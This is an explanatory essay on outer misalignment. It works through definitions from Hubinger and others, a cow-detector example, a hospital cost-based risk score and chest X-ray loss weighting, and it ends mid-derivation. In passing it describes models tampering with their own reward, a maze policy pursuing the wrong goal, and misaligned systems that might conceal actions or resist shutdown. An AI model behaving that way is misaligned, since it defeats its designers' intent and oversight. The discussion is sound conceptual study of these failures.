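# Outer misalignment as a property of loss functions and training setups

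## Loss functions, training setups and what outer misalignment means

Outer misalignment is an AI safety term for a mismatch between what a training process rewards and what the people who run it want. The vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who distinguished "outer" and "inner" alignment problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry about outer misalignment back at least to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

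Researchers sometimes apply the term "outer misalignment" to a formula, sometimes to a whole training run, and occasionally to the finished system. Choosing between these uses requires some knowledge of what a training process consists of.

### The parts of a training process

Suppose an engineer wants software that detects cows in photos. She collects a few thousand photos, and a person gives each one a label, either "cow" or "no cow". The software is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a photo's pixels as input and outputs a probability that the photo contains a cow.

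A loss function assigns a number to each output during training, with lower being better. A common choice for this sort of task is $-\ln p$ when the label is "cow" and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is "no cow", where $p$ is the network's probability that the photo contains a cow. On a photo of a cow, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training objective is the average loss over all the photos, a single number for the whole network. People often use "loss function" and "training objective" interchangeably, which is usually harmless, but the difference matters here because two engineers with the same loss function and different photo collections have different training objectives.

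The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. It is nearly always a version of gradient descent, which computes a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss on a handful of photos, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The training distribution is the mix of situations the photos come from. If the engineer took all of hers in meadows, cows on beaches have a frequency of zero in that distribution. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this case, in which a detector that learns from cows in grassy fields may come to rely on the background and miss a cow on sand. The training setup is everything the designers choose, including the objective, the labels, the photos, the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the optimizer.

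Many tasks have no labels giving the correct output. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment, such as a game, and a program or a person returns a number called the reward, where higher is better. Training produces a policy, which is a function from situations to actions (in a game, from what is on the screen to which button to press). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fit reinforcement learning into the same framework by treating the loss as the negative of the expected reward. The environment determines which situations come up, and therefore which outputs count towards the average, as the photo collection does for the cow detector.

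None of this makes the trained network an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it represents as goals. The cow detector turns pixels into a probability and need not represent any goal. Hubinger and colleagues have a stricter, mechanical test for a closely related idea. A system passes if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but fails the test, since the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, ordinary image classifiers have been optimized for low error by training but generally don't optimize for anything themselves. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best one would pass.

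In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave a reason to look inside a trained policy, even though its behaviour is much easier to observe. Suppose designers train a policy on small mazes, with a reward for reaching the exit and a green arrow always at the exit. A policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads for green arrows behave identically in these mazes, but differently in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the trained policy competently heads for the arrow in the larger maze, the fault is inner misalignment, because the reward was for reaching the exit, which is what the designers wanted.

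### Three definitions in three years

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues describe outer alignment as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". They also describe it as closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the "base objective", which is the criterion the training algorithm uses to select among possible systems. These two descriptions differ slightly. In reinforcement learning, they note, the base objective is generally the expected total reward, and that expectation depends on the environment as well as on the reward rule. So it is unclear from the original wording whether outer alignment concerns the rule itself or the rule averaged over a set of situations.

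Under either wording, outer misalignment doesn't depend on what the trained system is like, because it is a gap between a criterion and an intention, and both exist before training starts. In their conclusion, Hubinger and colleagues consider preventing trained systems from optimizing for anything. They suggest that an objective that departs somewhat from the programmers' intentions might then be safe in more situations, since the system might not push that objective to the extremes where it stops producing good results. This suggestion makes sense only if an objective can be imperfectly aligned even when the system it shapes has no goals.

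The 2019 definition uses the word "aligning", but it is not obvious what makes a function aligned with a goal, as Hubinger conceded in 2020. If designers want as much as possible of some quantity and the loss must be a rescaled copy of that quantity, hardly any useful loss would count as aligned. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that even in plain yes-or-no classification, engineers who care about the error rate often train on the hinge loss instead because it is easier to compute with. Few people would call that misaligned as long as a low hinge loss brings a low error rate.

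Hubinger's solution was to judge an objective by the systems that do well on it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) contains an informal version of this test: if training did produce a model that was trying to optimize the given loss or reward, would we like that model? Under the more formal version, also from 2020, an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, when it is trying to do what people want, even if it makes mistakes. It is unclear whether this can apply to a system that doesn't try to do anything, as the example of a hospital's risk score will show. The definition assumes perfect training and unlimited data so that an unlucky sample of photos, or an optimizer that stops too early, doesn't count against the objective.

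These two versions from 2020 differ more than they seem to. The informal one describes a model that tries to achieve a low loss, while the formal one covers every model that achieves the lowest loss, whatever goes on inside it. A flawless cow detector easily fits the formal version's condition on loss, but it is harder to decide whether the detector is intent aligned.

By 2021 Hubinger had made the definition part of a larger scheme, described in a reader's summary, *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning ..."*. A training goal is a description, in some mechanical detail, of the system the designers hope to get, with an explanation of why it would be safe and useful. A training rationale is their argument that the training setup will produce that system. For the cow detector, the goal might be a network that picks out cows by the visual features people use,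 and the rationale would be an argument that these photos, this architecture and this optimizer will produce such a network. The outer alignment problem is to select an objective such that "a model that optimizes for this objective" would be a desirable training goal. The inner problem is to find a training setup with a strong rationale for producing that model.

This narrows the term considerably. An engineer who never wanted a loss-minimizing model has no outer alignment problem in the 2021 sense, even if all her photos show a meadow. According to the notes, this means the split between outer and inner alignment is not fundamental, because a training plan can aim at good behaviour without any objective that would be good to optimize.

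Hubinger has used a broader definition of outer misalignment elsewhere. A reader asked in 2020 whether the training process as a whole could be outer misaligned, for example when a security hole lets a model tamper with its own reward. Hubinger replied that this would be an outer failure because the ways people or models can hack a loss function are part of its specification. The same reply put the objective, the loss function and the environment on the outer side, and the architecture, the optimization procedure and the inductive biases (the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well) on the inner side. Hubinger would describe the process as a whole only as "aligned", not "outer aligned".

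Later writers have used the two terms differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defines outer misalignment as an objective misspecified relative to the developer's intended goal, which is close to the 2019 wording. But it defines inner misalignment as any shortfall between the best possible solution and the trained one, which would include a vision model that misclassifies an occasional image. Hubinger himself has moved further from the 2019 wording. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than you are, a definition that concerns human supervisors and doesn't mention a loss function.

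### A gap that can be computed without an agent

It is possible to keep the core of the 2019 idea and drop all talk of trying. Take the set of systems that training could produce. For each system $s$, let $J(s)$ be the score that training assigns to it, higher being better; where training uses a loss, $J$ is minus the average loss. Let $U(s)$ be how well the system serves its designers once they put it to use. Write $s_J$ for the system with the highest $J$. The mismatch is the best attainable $U$ minus the $U$ of that system:

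$$\text{gap} = \max_{s} U(s) - U(s_J)$$

Here are three candidate cow detectors with made-up scores. A relies mostly on grass. B and C rely on the animal's shape, but C does so crudely.

| Candidate | J (score in training) | U (value to the designers) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

A does best on meadow photos, because grass is visible even where the cow is small or half hidden, but it is nearly useless on beach photos. The highest attainable $U$ is 8, from B. A has the highest $J$ but a $U$ of 2, so the gap is 8 − 2 = 6.

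Nothing is wrong with the loss function in this example. More meadow photos and longer training would only make A more certain to rank first. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue more generally that a system can minimize the expected loss exactly, with no error from sampling or the optimizer, and still fail an important requirement. This can happen because the loss penalizes the failure too lightly or because the distribution gives too little weight to the situations where it matters. They describe the alignment problem as the gap between what people really want and the proxy used in training, which includes both the loss function and the data distribution.

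Their main illustration is a self-driving network that learns to predict the paths human drivers take. On a wide road, a human may drift a little left or right, and a model that slightly misjudges the spread of these paths incurs a small loss on almost every trip. A model that predicts a 50% chance of hitting a rare hazard incurs a larger loss on that trip, but such trips are too rare to change the average much. A network that is better on wide roads and catastrophically worse at hazards can therefore have the better score. The gap between score and driving performance is the same size whether one blames the imitation loss or the rarity of hazards in the data.

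Only the top of the $J$ column matters to the gap. B and C are in the right order, and one overrated candidate does all the damage. If $J$ and $U$ are on the same scale, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \big[\max_s U(s) - J(s_J)\big] + \big[J(s_J) - U(s_J)\big]$$

With the numbers above this is (8 − 10) + (10 − 2), or −2 + 8. The second bracket is the amount by which training overrates the option it selects. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound of this kind on regret, the value lost by choosing according to the proxy, for any set of options and any proxy. A single large overestimate can cause a large regret, but underestimates do little harm unless the proxy badly underrates every reasonable option.

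The gap also depends on which candidates are available. If the engineer picks an architecture that cannot represent A, then B leads both columns and the gap falls to zero, even though the loss function and the photos have not changed. Hubinger accepted a version of this point for the 2020 definition, agreeing that, strictly, one should call a loss function aligned only with respect to some class of models.

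The gap concerns the system that maximizes $J$, which training may not produce. Maier and colleagues list three reasons for falling short: the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the sample may be unrepresentative, and the optimizer may stop too early. In practice all three apply. An optimizer that stopped at $J$ = 9 would give the engineer B, and she would be delighted with it, even though her objective still had a gap of 6. If the gap had been zero, the same early stop might have left her with a poor system.

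Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), economists writing about classifiers, use a different definition in *Misaligned by Design*. They call a loss function externally aligned if the model it produces, combined with a decision rule that turns the model's probabilities into actions, maximizes the human's expected utility. This definition doesn't require an agent either, but it applies to what training actually produces, and the decision rule, applied after training, can repair some faults.

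### When several systems tie for the best score

The formula assumes that only one system has the highest $J$. Suppose we add a fourth candidate, D, with $J$ = 10 and $U$ = 8, which does as well as A on meadow photos and still works on sand. A and D tie on $J$, so the gap is 6 if we use A as $s_J$ and 0 if we use D.

Ties are normal. Maier and colleagues write that a model satisfying its objective is *a member of* the set of optimal solutions, precisely because there may be several. They add that finite data make things worse, since far more functions fit a given sample than are optimal for the world it came from. Anyone who wants to call an objective aligned therefore has to choose between "all optimal systems are good" and "some optimal system is good". Hubinger's 2020 definition takes "all", which amounts to using the worst of the tied systems:

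$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = \max_s U(s) - \min_{s \in \arg\max J} U(s)$$

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the "some" version. For the four cow detectors, "all" gives 6 and "some" gives 0.

The word "all" makes the definition very demanding. The forum discussion *the loss function doesn't capture what you really want* tests it on tic-tac-toe, with a reward of +1 for winning. It is hard to think of a reward closer to what the designer wants, but it fails the test because a model that sets its own reward to +1, or repeatedly shows itself a won board, is also optimal. A model that plays perfectly throughout training and does something terrible afterwards would also get a top score in training. Some writers count such results against the definition. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* deals with a related worry about predictors that allow for the possibility that they are inside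 a simulation. It dismisses a reading on which "almost nothing is outer aligned" as a bad definition, and proposes holding such facts about the environment fixed when deciding what counts as optimal performance.

Requiring only that some optimal system be good is too weak a definition to be of much use. If a loss function returns zero whatever the network does, every system is optimal. At least one of those systems is good, so the objective counts as perfectly aligned.

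A natural compromise, and probably what most engineers have in mind, is to weight the tied systems by how likely training is to arrive at each. But those likelihoods depend on the optimizer, the starting parameters and the architecture, so anyone who weights the systems this way is assessing the rest of the training setup along with the objective.

### Whose U?

The other column of the table is also difficult, because sources differ on whose goals or values the objective should match. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) used the programmers' intended goal as the standard. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) cites the same paper but restates outer alignment as a match between the objective and "the human values", a different and much broader standard. Autor and colleagues give a more concrete example, software that advises on chest X-rays. The engineer's preferences might reflect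 those of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the company that employs the engineer.

Changing the standard can change the verdict even if the training stays the same. Suppose a dairy farmer whose cameras all point at meadows would value the original three detectors at 9, 7 and 3. A is now best in both columns, and the gap falls from 6 to 0.

The engineer could also revise the $U$ column after the fact, which Großmann objects to. Intentions are not directly observable. An intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so unless someone fixes it independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later count as unintended. Großmann compares the proper procedure with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. For the cow detector, the engineer would have to decide, before the first beach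 photo comes in, whether beaches matter.

When a trained system lets people down, the loss function, some other part of the setup, or the system itself may be at fault, and which one is at fault may depend on who is asking. We can ask which of the three is misaligned, and relative to whose intent, in the cases of a hospital risk score, a pneumonia classifier, social media feeds, a simulated racing boat, a code-writing system and language models trained on coding tests.

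## A hospital risk score trained to predict cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so these organizations use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the largest tools ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost.

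For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained this tool's scores, inputs and training objective, along with the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely see all of these for a commercial product. The tool is a regression, in the broad sense of a formula fitted to past data that outputs a number, and few people would think it has goals. It is therefore a good test of whether an objective can be misaligned when the resulting system is not an agent.

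### What the score did

The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were White. For each patient and year, the software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor background information and a prompt to consider enrollment.

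The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was a normal choice, because sicker people cost more on average and insurers already have the figures. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without this gap by repeatedly replacing a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. We shouldn't expect a real score to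 reach that figure, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict.

Checking the score against costs would have revealed very little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. A lack of insurance cannot explain this difference, since all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in doctors and worse treatment by them. They conclude that an accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

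### A perfect prediction that ranks patients wrongly

A made-up example shows why predicting cost accurately doesn't help. Suppose a patient's care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, minus $3,000 if the patient lives far from a clinic and so misses some treatment. Ana has five conditions and lives far away, so her care costs 5 × 2,000 − 3,000 = $7,000. Ben has four conditions and lives next door to the clinic, so his care costs 4 × 2,000 = $8,000. An accurate cost prediction therefore ranks Ben above Ana, even though she has more conditions.

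A regression can learn to predict cost by minimizing squared error, a standard loss function that averages the squared differences between predictions and true values. A perfect regression predicts $7,000 for Ana and $8,000 for Ben, so its loss is zero. If the program has one place left, Ben gets it, although Ana is sicker.

Any formula that avoids this mistake has a higher loss. The most accurate predictions that don't put Ben ahead are $7,500 for both patients. Each is off by $500, so the loss is 250,000. Putting Ana ahead raises the loss further. More data or a better optimizer would therefore only make the wrong ranking more likely.

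If each condition adds $c$ dollars and some patients cost $d$ dollars less than others who are equally sick, a score that predicts cost perfectly ranks those patients as if they had $d/c$ fewer conditions. In this example, $d/c$ is 1.5, so Ana ranks level with someone near the clinic who has 3.5 conditions.

The mismatch appears only when a hospital trains on cost and then uses the output to rank patients by need. Squared error is a common loss function, and it works well here if the label is the number of conditions, because the ideal predictions are then 5 and 4 and Ana comes first. The cost labels correctly record what each patient's care cost, and the hospital's finance department could use the same predictions unchanged to plan next year's budget.

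The manufacturer's data support this diagnosis. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

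### What other labels would have done

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, in the same way but with different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each predictor on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

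| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor did best on the outcome it was trained for and reasonably well on the other two. The share of Black patients in the top group, however, nearly doubles from the first row to the last, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy might have missed this difference.

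This is also a real version of the J and U table for the cow detectors. If the share of costs stands for the training score and the share of chronic conditions for what the hospital wanted, the total-cost predictor is best in the first column and worst in the second, where it trails the best predictor by 4.3 percentage points (14.8 − 10.5). That figure depends on the assumption that a count of chronic conditions measures need, and Obermeyer and colleagues say there is no single, precise way to measure health.

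These programs are partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made the manufacturer's choice of a cost label reasonable. But they add that the programs work mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money should therefore have looked for avoidable costs. The total-cost predictor's top group accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the top group of a predictor trained on them. So total cost was a poor match even for the financial aim, though the gap is smaller there.

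Doctors had the final say for many patients but corrected the ranking only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Autor and colleagues' point that a decision rule can repair some faults after training therefore holds here, although this rule needs a second predictor trained on a better label.

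### When more information makes the ranking worse

Giving a score more information about each patient can make it worse. Suppose the regression for Ana and Ben uses the number of conditions but not the distance from the clinic, and that half of the patients with any given number of conditions live far away. The best cost prediction is then $2,000 per condition minus $1,500, or $8,500 for Ana and $6,500 for Ben. Both predictions are off by $1,500, but Ana ranks first. If the engineers add distance as an input, the predictions become perfect and Ben moves ahead of her.

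Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let $Y$ be the true outcome (need) and $Y'$ the proxy (cost). Let $\hat Y_X$ be the best prediction of cost from some inputs $X$, and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ the best prediction of cost once the engineers add further inputs $Z$. Their theorem, slightly rearranged, gives the change in squared error on *need*:

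$$E[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-E[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2]=E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y_{X,Z}\mid X)]-2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)]$$

The variance term, which is never negative, measures how far the new inputs spread out the predictions for patients who previously looked identical. The covariance term is positive if the new inputs raise the predictions for patients who are sicker. Extra inputs therefore reduce the error on need only if they track need closely enough for the covariance term to outweigh the variance term. In the example, distance adds no information about health once we know the number of conditions, so the covariance is zero and the error on need must rise.

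Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra inputs generally do help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. A cost label with only this kind of error would have been much less of a problem.

They also tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the 128-input model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Because the 22 extra inputs were tested together, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference. Race was among the demographic variables, although the commercial score excluded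 it.

The two models had the same label and the same use, but one chose patients better than the other. The label and its use are enough to establish a mismatch, but the harm also depends on the inputs, because they determine which formulas training can find. Similarly, in the cow detector example, an architecture that couldn't represent the grass detector closed the gap.

### Choosing a label before training

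Researchers have since looked for ways to catch a bad label early. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a test that needs only a small sample, here 1,024 patients with equal numbers of each race. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it, to estimate how much data it takes to learn the patterns in each group. If that amount differs greatly between the Black and White patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label is probably picking out different kinds of patient.

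The difference between the races was 0.47 on the test's logarithmic scale for total costs, and it was also significant for avoidable costs. For chronic conditions, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gulamali and colleagues point out that predictors for all three labels have similar predictive power, so the common practice of comparing accuracy between groups would not have identified the two cost labels as bad. Their own test could also miss a bad label if it was equally bad for both groups, because the test compares the groups with each other.

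In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) say reviewers should ask the people proposing a study what it is trying to measure, whether the proxy tracks that in every population where the model will be used, and whether the proxy might reflect access to care instead. They judge a representation by its intended use, so the same variable can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another, as cost was adequate for budgeting but not for ranking patients.

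They also argue that the cost label would have passed conventional validity checks. That is clearly right for checks of predictive accuracy, but less convincing for checks of whether a variable measures what it is supposed to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a check of the second kind, by comparing cost with illness separately for each race. The failure was probably that nobody had run this check earlier.

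### Does the term require an agent?

Adebamowo and colleagues call the use of cost for need "a misalignment between target and proxy", and their account doesn't depend on the regression having a goal. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* likewise applies "outer aligned" to prediction tasks. But these uses are only weak evidence that the term fits here, and several well-known definitions make it hard to call anything about the risk score misaligned.

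Hubinger's definition of outer alignment in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) requires every optimal model to be intent aligned, but he defines "intent aligned" only for agents. Roughly, an agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing its objective would not involve actions that people would judge to be bad.

It is unclear how the definition applies to a regression. If a regression cannot be intent aligned because it is not an agent, then every objective for training regressions is outer misaligned, even one that produces flawless predictions of need. If the condition covers only optimal models that are agents, then no regression can violate it, and the cost label counts as outer aligned. Or perhaps the definition does not apply to regressions at all. A definition should at least distinguish the cost label from a better one, and none of these readings does.

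A footnote in the same post addresses this problem by specifying that the objective is a "behavioral objective", which an observer could in principle recover by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward from behavior. We could treat the score and the hospital's cutoff together as a policy that enrolls the patients with the highest expected costs. The inferred objective would then be something like "enroll the most expensive patients". A policy that pursued this objective perfectly would enroll Ben instead of Ana, which the hospital would judge to be bad, so the cost objective counts as outer misaligned.

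This is the right answer, but it sets a very low bar for agency. A commenter on a later essay by Richard Ngo pointed out that any policy is optimal for *some* reward function. A thermostat and a printed table of insurance premiums both have behavioral objectives in this sense. If that is enough to make something an agent, the requirement excludes almost nothing, and Hubinger's definition doesn't need it.

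Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) takes a stricter view. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how valuable the policy estimates those outcomes to be. Policies without goals are "neither aligned nor misaligned". The risk score may well contain a representation of expensive care, but it has no goals in Ngo's sense because it doesn't rate expensive outcomes as better than cheap ones. Ngo defines an outer alignment failure as a misaligned goal that different training rewards could have prevented, so the risk score cannot be an example of one.

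But the same essay contains two other accounts, and both give the opposite verdict. The first is based on behavior. An outer alignment failure occurs when a policy acts competently but undesirably and the original reward function gives that behavior a high reward. Ngo says the concepts could also apply to models trained with loss functions, and the risk score fits easily. It predicted cost competently and with low error, but prioritized the wrong patients. The second account is based on cause, and a failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible for it. The manufacturer's experiment is unusually direct evidence that the label was mainly responsible, since changing it removed 84% of the excess with everything else held fixed.

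Ngo mostly uses the goal-based account because he thinks the behavioral one draws too much attention to failures of existing systems and too little to more goal-directed future systems. That is a sensible reason for someone who studies those future systems to prefer the goal-based account, but a weak reason to conclude that the cost objective wasn't misaligned in any way.

Official documents have not settled on one definition either. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a model is misaligned when it "acquires goals" that conflict with its developers' intentions. But their glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and does not mention goals. An early chatbot that threatened users also counts as misaligned in the report, simply because nobody had intended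 its outputs. The goal-based wording comes from a discussion of how people might lose control of general-purpose AI, where goals matter, and was not meant for classifying hospital software.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same split among philosophers. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales treat misalignment as a property of goals, Joe Carlsmith treats it as a property of behavior, and Leonard Dung allows for goals, values or an objective function that the system optimizes. Even Carlsmith's definition involves some agency, because it counts only unintended behavior that results from problems with the system's own objectives. A regression that outputs predicted costs has no objectives in that sense, although people used an objective to build it.

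There is a practical argument for judging misalignment by behavior. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, alignment research therefore aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". If researchers had to establish that a system has goals before calling its training objective misaligned, they would have to postpone judgment on many systems already in use.

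### A mismatch between an objective and a use

Most of the goal-based definitions concern trained systems, whereas outer misalignment, as Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in 2019, concerns the objective. One can consistently hold that the regression is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it has no goals, and that its training objective was badly matched to what the hospital wanted.

The mismatch can be described without ascribing a goal to the regression. The hospital wanted to rank patients by need, but the training objective rewarded accurate predictions of cost. The formula that best predicts cost is worse at finding sick patients than other formulas trained on the same data. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the difference in chronic conditions, blood pressure and the makeup of the program, and those measurements don't depend on whether the regression has an inner life. A mismatch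 does require someone to want something, but the goal of the people at the hospital is enough to meet that requirement.

A skeptic might accept this account but ask why it needs the word "misaligned". Cost was the wrong target variable, and statisticians have long warned about choosing the wrong target. "Wrong target variable" would be the more useful description for an engineer at the manufacturer, because it identifies what needs to be replaced.

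"Misaligned" refers to a purpose, whereas "wrong target variable" can suggest that cost is a bad thing to predict in general. "Misaligned" also suggests that doing better on the objective may not help, which is true of the cost label but not of a label that is merely noisy. But "label bias" implies much the same, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved their theorem without using the word "alignment". The main advantage of "misaligned" is that it also covers training without a target variable, such as reinforcement learning in a game, where there are no labels to check for the mistake.

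Calling the risk score "misaligned" can also mislead, because people associate the word with agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might conceal what it does or resist being shut down, and a reader could easily imagine something similar about a hospital's risk score. But most of the problem went away when the manufacturer changed the label and retrained the formula. It is clearer to say that the cost objective was misaligned with the aim of ranking patients by need, and that the regression predicted cost accurately.

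## A pneumonia classifier trained on doctors' priorities

The hospital's cost label misdescribed what the hospital wanted, and training on it also produced a bad ranking. Because both faults were present, we can't tell from that case which one makes an objective misaligned. The two faults occur separately in experiments by Autor and colleagues on chest X-rays. The researchers trained some classifiers on a loss function that accounted for how much worse it is to miss a case of pneumonia than to raise a false alarm. They trained others on a loss function that ignored this difference, then adjusted the outputs with a simple formula. The adjusted classifiers did better, even when the researchers scored both kinds with the loss function that accounted for the difference.

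### Weights during training or afterwards

A missed pneumonia can threaten a patient's life, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience. Engineers commonly build such priorities into the loss by giving each diagnosis a weight. If $y$ is the correct diagnosis, $w_y$ is its weight, and $p_y$ is the probability the network gave it, the loss is $-w_y \ln p_y$. Autor and colleagues made the weight for pneumonia 99 times the weight for any other diagnosis. If the other weights are 1, a network that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on a healthy patient and 68.6 on a patient with pneumonia. This practice assumes that training on people's actual objective produces better performance on that objective, which Autor and colleagues call the "aligned learning premise."

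To test it, they used 112,120 chest X-rays with automatically generated disease labels. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label (one of fourteen diseases, or "No Finding") and set aside 20% of them for testing. In "weighted training", they trained a neural network on the weighted loss. In "ex post weighting", they trained the same kind of network with all weights equal, then multiplied each predicted probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to one. Under both procedures, the final diagnosis was the one with the highest number.

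The researchers ran each procedure five times because random choices during training make results vary. Besides the weighted loss, they measured "classification utility", which gives credit for correct diagnoses, and 99 times as much for the emphasized disease. They repeated this with three other diseases in place of pneumonia. The table shows the averages.

| Emphasized disease | Share of training images | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
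|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (cloudy lung tissue) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

For pneumonia, applying the weights after training rather than during it lowered the weighted loss by 7%. The worst of those five runs had a loss of 0.755, lower than the 0.796 of the best run of weighted training. The two sets of runs overlapped on this measure only for infiltration.

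The results for utility are weaker. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for a collapsed lung, but stayed the same to three decimal places for an enlarged heart and infiltration. Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences in utility, because a diagnosis changes only when one probability overtakes another. Still, a doctor who saw only the final diagnoses would have had no reason to prefer either procedure for two of the four diseases. A similar experiment with everyday images showed the same pattern. When the emphasized class was cats, the weighted loss fell by more than a quarter, from 0.033 to 0.024, but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989.

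The researchers chose the 99-to-1 ratio themselves rather than asking doctors for it. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated from radiologists' decisions that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the average ratio from this research as about 6.7 to 1. So the experiments test much more lopsided priorities than radiologists seem to have.

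### How weighting changes what is worth learning

Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possible diagnoses, pneumonia and no pneumonia, and that what the network can detect in an X-ray puts the probability of pneumonia at $q$. If the network outputs $p$, its expected weighted loss is

$$L(p) = -wq\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which means $wq/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the best output:

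$$p^* = \frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

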